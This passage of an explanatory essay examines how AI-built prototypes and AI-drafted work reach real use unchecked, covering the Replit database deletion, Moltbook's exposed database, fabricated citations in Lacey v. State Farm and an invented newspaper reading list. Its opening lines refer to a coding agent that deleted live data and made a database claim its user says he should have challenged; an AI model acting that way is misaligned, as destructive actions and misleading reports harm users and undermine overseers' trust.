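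According to SaaStr, Replit planned to move existing apps to separate test and live databases automatically, which would protect even people who hadn't noticed that a hobby project now held customer records. But a separate test database doesn't stop a live app from showing one customer's records to another, and SaaStr thought the planning mode still fell short of a true code freeze.

Lemkin changed his habits too. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the database. He kept building apps with AI. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* advises readers to allow about a month for a production-ready app and to spend 60 percent of that time on testing.

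### Moltbook

Moltbook was a Reddit-like site where AI agents posted and people could only watch. Its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, launched it on 28 January 2026. He said he wanted to give his AI agent a purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*). The agent built the site from his instructions, and Schlicht said publicly that he hadn't written any of the code.

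According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht and his agent made a working prototype and released it publicly. More than 10,000 agents joined in the first two days. Five days after Schlicht started work, the site claimed to have 1.5 million.

Moltbook was meant for the public from its first day and collected other people's data as soon as they signed up, so it wasn't a private prototype that drifted into public use. Schlicht built a public service with the amount of checking that suits a private experiment, and its rapid growth made that mistake more serious.

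On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes they had found a way to read and change everything in its main database. A setting that should have limited each visitor's access was missing. The database held private messages, about 35,000 email addresses, and the credentials that controlled 1.5 million agents, which belonged to only 17,000 people.

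Published counts of the email addresses differ. Carrier Management (2026) reports more than 6,000, but that figure covers only the owners of agents. Wiz also found 29,631 addresses from early-access sign-ups for another Moltbook product. The two groups add up to about 35,600, which probably accounts for Wiz's total.

Nobody has published a record of what Schlicht checked before the launch. Gal Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, told Fortune that Schlicht "didn't do any security at all in the database" (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). Nagli was judging from outside, and Wiz sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about apps like this. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, and the Moltbook team accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

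The repair took four rounds, and between rounds the site's operators needed an outsider to tell them that the problem wasn't solved. Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 (UTC), and the last fix was in place at 01:00. After the first two fixes, the researchers could no longer read the most sensitive data, but they could still edit anyone's posts. After the third, they found the list of early-access addresses.

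O'Reilly had also offered to help. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, he recalled Schlicht answering, "I'm just going to give everything to AI." If O'Reilly's account of this private exchange is accurate, Schlicht was asking AI to repair a flaw that AI had left in the site, and he had no obvious way to judge the repair himself. Carrier Management reported that Schlicht didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, though Wiz says the Moltbook team thanked it for its help.

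Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and didn't report that anyone had misused the flaw. But it couldn't vouch for posts and votes from the period when anyone could have changed them. Some private messages contained credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI's, so a stranger could have run up bills on accounts outside Moltbook.

The people at risk were mostly Moltbook's users, and Schlicht did well. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta bought the site in March and hired him and his co-founder, Ben Parr, on undisclosed terms. A builder who counts only his own losses in L could conclude from this outcome that launching without a security review was a good decision.

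### Why nobody notices the change

Willison warns that good prototypes can come under pressure to go into production. That process is slower than either of these incidents, but both help to explain why a builder might miss the change.

When a prototype works, its builder has little reason to check it further. Moltbook worked as its users expected: agents could post, and people could read the posts. An exposed database doesn't slow a site down or produce an error message. Lemkin's test version also behaved normally while it shared a database with the live one. Using a program shows whether its features work, but rarely shows who else can see the data or what an agent could delete.

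Releasing software also used to involve more steps. Someone had to set up a server, copy the program to it and often ask a colleague for access, and any of these steps could prompt a question about security. Lemkin wrote that on Replit he could describe an app, test it and put it into production "all in one seamless flow", and he called clicking the button to deploy it a "pure dopamine hit". If an app is already online, a colleague can give a customer access by forwarding the link, without the builder doing anything.

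The stakes can also rise with each new user. In an example with invented numbers, an app has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious security flaw (p = 0.1). An outside review costs $500 (c) and would find the flaw 80 percent of the time (d = 0.8). A leak would do $50 of harm to each user, so L is $50 times the number of users.

| Users | L | Average saving from a review | Worth $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
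| 10 | $500 | $40 | No |
| 125 | $6,250 | $500 | Break-even |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

The review becomes worthwhile when the app gets its 126th user, but the builder sees nothing unusual when that user arrives. Moltbook passed this point almost immediately. An app that gains two users a week would take more than a year, and by then its builder might not have thought about the code for months.

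This kind of drift is probably most likely in internal tools, which Lemkin listed among the things vibe coding is perfect for. Suppose an office manager asks an AI to build a page where six colleagues can enter their holidays. Other departments start using it, someone adds a field for sick leave, and the payroll clerk begins copying the totals into people's wages. The page now holds medical information and affects what people are paid, although everyone still thinks of it as the holiday page. A case like this also has no launch or sudden collapse for a journalist to report.

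Written tiers can help, but only if people go back to them. SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding* says its advice is for commercial apps with paying customers, and that most of it won't apply to a simple workout tracker or to-do list. That distinction is sensible at the start of a project. But if a coach later shared her workout tracker with forty clients and they began recording their injuries in it, she would have no reason to reopen a guide that mostly didn't apply to her when she first read it.

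A rule based on a visible event would be easier to follow. SaaStr's later guide says that security becomes the main concern "the moment you create a database". That rule would be too strict for a private recipe collection, but a person can tell when they have created a database. A builder could also have an app reviewed when anyone outside her team gets a login, or when it first stores another person's details.

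### Builders who can't judge the code

Even someone who notices that the stakes have risen may not be able to do much about it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources about vibe coding. They extracted 518 short accounts of what people did or thought, of which 132 were about checking:

| What the account described | Share of the 132 accounts |
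|---|---|
| Skipping checks | 36% |
| Testing, reviewing or editing the code by hand | 29% |
| Trusting the code without verifying it | 18% |
| Asking the AI to check its own work | 10% |
| Something else, such as running the code once | 7% |

These are shares of accounts, not of people. One article could supply several accounts, and some came from commentators describing what others do. For example, a general remark that businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically counted as an account of uncritical trust.

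Fawzy and colleagues also chose their sources in a way that made skipped checks look more common. They treated little or no testing as one sign that a source was about vibe coding, and they excluded sources in which experienced developers supervised the AI critically without skipping checks. Because their review leaves out many careful people, it can't show how rare such people are. It is better evidence of the ways people avoid checking.

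The review found many accounts of rapid success, but also some of people without programming experience who got stuck at the first bug they couldn't diagnose. It also mentions analysts and policy staff who built automations and public-facing forms without involving their IT departments. Skipping IT saves time, but it leaves out the colleague most likely to ask what data a form collects.

Fawzy and colleagues recommend never moving vibe-coded software into production without tests, code review and a record of why someone accepted each AI-written change. The record would help a new owner work out which risks the original builder knew about. But a person who can't read code would need someone else to do the review.

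In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), the same researchers, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, compared people with different amounts of experience. They recruited 162 vibe coders through Prolific, divided equally among people with no programming training, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of AI-generated code. All tended to agree that it could look well structured, but that it sometimes looked correct and then behaved incorrectly.

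The groups differed more in what they did about it. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only people without training said they never do. People without training were also more likely than the professionals to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the AI's code.

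But the difference in checking wasn't consistent across questions. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they agreed that they run AI-generated code without checking it first, or that they test or review it carefully before using it. They may mean different things by "carefully". A professional might look at how a program decides who can open a file, while someone without training might click every button and confirm that the right page appears. In the inequality, they could have similar ideas about p and still differ greatly in d.

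Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how people spent their time, the experience groups no longer predicted how people checked. People who did more coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often, regardless of their experience group. The groupings were also unreliable, since 25 of 96 people classified themselves differently when asked again four weeks later. The survey can't establish that writing code makes people check more, because careful people may prefer to write more of their own.

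Some of the people least able to judge code were using it for serious work:

| Used vibe coding for | No training | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes or demos | 9% | 24% | 28% |
| Production work for a job | 17% | 15% | 33% |

Each group had 54 people, so the first column represents five people who made prototypes and nine who did production work. These numbers are very small, and people without training may have understood "production" loosely. Still, the results suggest that some builders never think of their software as a prototype. Someone who asks an AI for a booking form and puts it on the company's website the same afternoon skips the stage where a developer would normally decide whether the code was ready.

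The survey covered checking in general, so it can't show whether the nine people who did production work checked that work more closely than their hobby projects. A person who can't read code can still try the app with two accounts, ask a developer to look at it, or keep sensitive data out of it. Lemkin and Schlicht could both have done checks like these, because neither needed to understand every line of code to ask whether the live data was separate and protected.

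### Harmless cases that nobody counts

The Replit and Moltbook cases show how quickly built software can cause harm when it takes on real data, but not how often it does. Prototypes that move into production without trouble rarely make the news. SaaStr says in *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* that it put three AI-assisted apps into production in 30 days, and its later guide covers five. Lemkin's July project might have been another if the agent had left his contacts alone.

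A list of incidents can't be turned into a rate without a count of all the prototypes that went into production. Twenty known harmful cases would be a rate of 10 percent if 200 prototypes had gone into production, and 0.001 percent if two million had. Nagli told Fortune that Wiz had found the same kind of exposure in many other vibe-coded apps, but he didn't say how many apps Wiz had examined. Hand-written prototypes leak data too, so even a reliable rate for AI-built apps would need to be compared with the rate for hand-written ones.

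The missing cases could also make the problem look smaller than it is. Lemkin was posting about his project every day when the database disappeared, and Moltbook was famous enough to attract two sets of security researchers within a week. Few people would examine a holiday page used by one company. If it exposed everyone's sick leave, the staff might never find out, and the page would be counted as harmless.

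Research on vibe coding has not yet filled this gap. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found more reports of prototyping than of production use. Production use isn't necessarily rarer, since people may write less about it, and the reviewers list it among the subjects that need further study.

Companies that both build and host apps can see when an app gets its first outside visitor. They could take a random sample of apps at that point and have experts look for serious flaws. Checking the same apps again six months later would show how many had gained users or sensitive data, and whether anyone had reviewed the code in the meantime.

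## An AI-generated outline that became a court filing

Unlike a builder who keeps using her own prototype, a colleague who receives a draft may not know how it was made and may mistake unchecked work for finished work. This happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit in the federal court for the Central District of California.

Jackie Lacey, a former Los Angeles district attorney, was suing her insurer, State Farm, in a dispute that began when her husband held a gun in the doorway of their home in 2020, according to *Ex-LA DA's Atty's AI Use 'Affirmatively Misled' Special Master* (Sawicki, 2025). They disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could keep confidential. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as *special master*, an outsider who handles part of a case. His sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025) includes sworn statements from three of Lacey's lawyers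 about what they checked and what they assumed.

### From outline to brief

On 7 April 2025, Wilner asked both sides for a brief, or written argument, on whether he should read some of the disputed documents himself. Lacey had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial in another case, so on 9 April he emailed K&L Gates an outline. He had researched it partly with Google's Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and one from Westlaw. He didn't check the citations before sending it or mention that he had used AI.

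An associate at K&L Gates wrote a brief from the outline and added cases he had found himself. A partner there commented on the argument. On 13 April, Copeland approved the text and said his firm would finalise and file it, which it did around noon the next day. Wilner accepted that the K&L Gates lawyers hadn't known AI had been used, but noted that they hadn't asked.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases didn't exist, and several quotations from real cases were fake. Other mistakes were minor, such as wrong page numbers. Copeland wasn't sure whether the tools or his own note-taking had caused the errors, but Wilner blamed the AI.

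The brief impressed Wilner, so he looked up some of the decisions it cited to learn more. One didn't contain the passage quoted from it, and he couldn't find a second decision at all. At about 4 p.m. he emailed the lawyers about both.

### The corrected version

Two hours later, Wilner received a corrected brief that addressed only the two citations he had asked about. The associate's covering email said they had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen AI errors remained, apparently including the second invented case. One of the corrections used a genuine quotation but cited the wrong page for it.

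The lawyers should have rechecked everything after Wilner's email. It was strong evidence of a high p in the inequality for when a check is worth making, since a typing slip doesn't usually produce a court decision that never happened. The K&L Gates partner realised that the citation check had gone wrong, but thought the trouble was probably limited to those two items and came from difficulties with the filing system. Copeland had more reason to suspect the rest, because he knew where the outline had come from.

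Lawyers in other cases have made similarly narrow corrections. Masnick reported on Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for a US campaign group, caught citing fake cases, had filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations didn't exist and removed the quotation marks, but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place.

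The use of AI in *Lacey* became known only after Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and review every citation. On 5 May he threw out their briefs and refused their requests concerning the disputed documents. He also ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem and the rest went towards State Farm's legal costs.

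Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He criticised the undisclosed use of AI and the failure to check the citations, but thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part. He didn't penalise anyone individually, because he considered their apologies sincere. He meant the sanctions mainly to deter other lawyers.

The lawyers argued that they had described the law correctly and that State Farm, which filed its own brief the same day, hadn't relied on theirs. Wilner didn't accept this. The invented cases had helped to persuade him, and he had nearly cited them in an order. Lacey didn't have to pay any of the money, but she lost this part of her case because of a mistake she had no part in.

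### Why nobody checked the outline

| Lawyer | What he reviewed before filing | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Ellis George | The draft and its revisions, but not the citations | The people writing the brief would check the citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | The cases he had found himself | The citations in the outline had already been checked |
| Partner, K&L Gates | The general argument and examples | The final preparations would include a citation check |

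Copeland thought of the outline as preliminary notes. Ellis George later said Copeland had described it as "not intended to be a guide". The associate saw a detailed document full of case citations, from a senior lawyer at his former firm, and assumed the research had been checked. The outline didn't show which citations Copeland had verified.

Invented numbers can show how each man's choice could seem sensible. Suppose an outline researched with AI has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious citation error, which would cost the firms $30,000. A $500 check would catch the error 90 percent of the time, so it would save $5,400 on average, before subtracting its cost. But the associate thinks a careful colleague has already checked the outline, so he puts the chance of an error at 1 percent and expects a check to save only $270. Copeland knows about the AI but expects a later check to catch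 95 percent of any errors, so he also expects his own check to save only $270. Both skip the check because it costs more than they expect it to save, and any error in the outline reaches the court.

This excuse is weakest for Copeland. Under federal rules, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. Copeland's signature was on the brief, his firm had taken over the final preparations, and he knew about the AI. The sworn statements also come from people facing sanctions, and each firm had an interest in stressing what the other had agreed to do, although Wilner saw no reason to doubt the statements.

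Looking up all 27 citations would have taken two and a quarter hours at five minutes each. A random sample of five would have included at least one of the nine faulty citations about 89 percent of the time.

Someone building alone, whose prototype slowly gains users, knows that nobody has read the code but may not notice that the stakes have risen. The lawyers were in almost the opposite position. They knew that the brief was going to a court and exactly when. Reminding the associate of the stakes might not have helped, since he was already verifying the cases he had found himself. He needed to know where the other cases had come from. Everyone working on the brief also had colleagues to rely on for a check, which a lone builder doesn't have.

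A handover can also leave the last person too little time to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case involving a brief that contained invented authorities. A local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

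### A reading list of invented books

Unchecked AI output also reached newspaper readers after someone passed it on. On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in a special section that also went out with *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Fortune (2025) reports that more than half of the books didn't exist. The list attributed one nonexistent book, *Tidewater*, to the novelist Isabel Allende, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

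The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and hadn't checked the results. King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with content, licensed the section to the *Sun-Times*. Willison (2025) quotes an executive at the paper's owner saying that nobody there had reviewed the section. The owner didn't usually review sections from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher.

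As in *Lacey*, the recipient trusted the source and didn't know about the AI. But Buscaglia supplied finished work rather than notes for someone else to develop, so he had less reason to expect a later check. According to The Public's Radio's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he told NPR that the paper trusted the content it bought to be accurate and that he had betrayed that trust. The newspaper's failure to check was also a standing practice, whereas the one in *Lacey* came from a misunderstanding between colleagues over one busy weekend.

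The stakes for readers were low, since a fake recommendation would waste little more than the time spent searching for the book. A light check would have been enough, because with more than half the titles fake, looking up five at random would have turned up at least one fake at least 96 percent of the time. King Features fired Buscaglia. The head of the paper's parent company said it was also "unacceptable" that readers hadn't been told the section came from outside the newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*.

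### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The total was 1,455 on 17 May. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

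These totals don't give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented cases that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws before any court mentions them. Coverage is also better for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain.

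Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI, which is very uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so an error rate based on its results could vary almost tenfold.

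The count is an even worse measure of how often handovers go wrong. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who usually have no colleagues to pass a draft to.

Researchers can count errors more systematically when they can examine every document. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references, and that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of such errors.

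### Rules, training and automated checks

Courts and professional bodies have responded with orders about AI use, ethics opinions and training courses, but the problem persisted, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* One US state has since changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Penalties have also grown. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees, and the court recommended finding the lawyer incompetent to practise.

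A firm's AI policy can miss work that comes from outside the firm. K&L Gates already blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without specific training, and neither of its lawyers who gave statements in *Lacey* had access to CoCounsel. The invented cases arrived by email from another firm. Copeland had attended training on CoCounsel and knew the State Bar's guidance on AI. The lawyer who removed only the quotation marks chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. These cases show that policies and training aren't enough, but they may still prevent other errors, which would go unreported.

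Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, advises lawyers to treat every AI-generated document as the work of a first-day clerk and check every line. This is good advice for someone in Copeland's position, but the associate couldn't have followed it without knowing that AI was involved.

A rule that applies to every filing avoids this problem. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Anyone who cited an invented unpublished case would then have to fabricate the decision too. But the two invented cases in *Lacey* had citations in the style of published decisions, so the proposal wouldn't have covered them.

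Software can also check citations without knowing who wrote them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI models look for them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, had these results:

| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% |
| Citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
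| Real case misrepresented | 84.0% |
| Quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A tool this good would probably have caught both invented cases in *Lacey* and most of the false quotations. But the errors it missed could become more important. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law, which are harder to spot than a nonexistent case.

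Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI for the decline. Liu and colleagues found that free versions of ChatGPT weren't consistently improving at legal citations, but the newest model they compared was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Heavier penalties, better checking and the shift to subtler errors may also have contributed to the decline. The most recent figures could rise as Charlotin finds more cases. To find out whether a verification rule works, researchers would need to audit filings from courts that adopted one and from similar courts that didn't.

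The simplest habit when handing over work is to note which citations came from AI and which ones somebody has looked up. Copeland could have added such a note to his outline in a few seconds. But a note can disappear when someone copies a paragraph into another document, so the person who signs the filing still needs to look up every case, however much they trust the colleague who supplied it.
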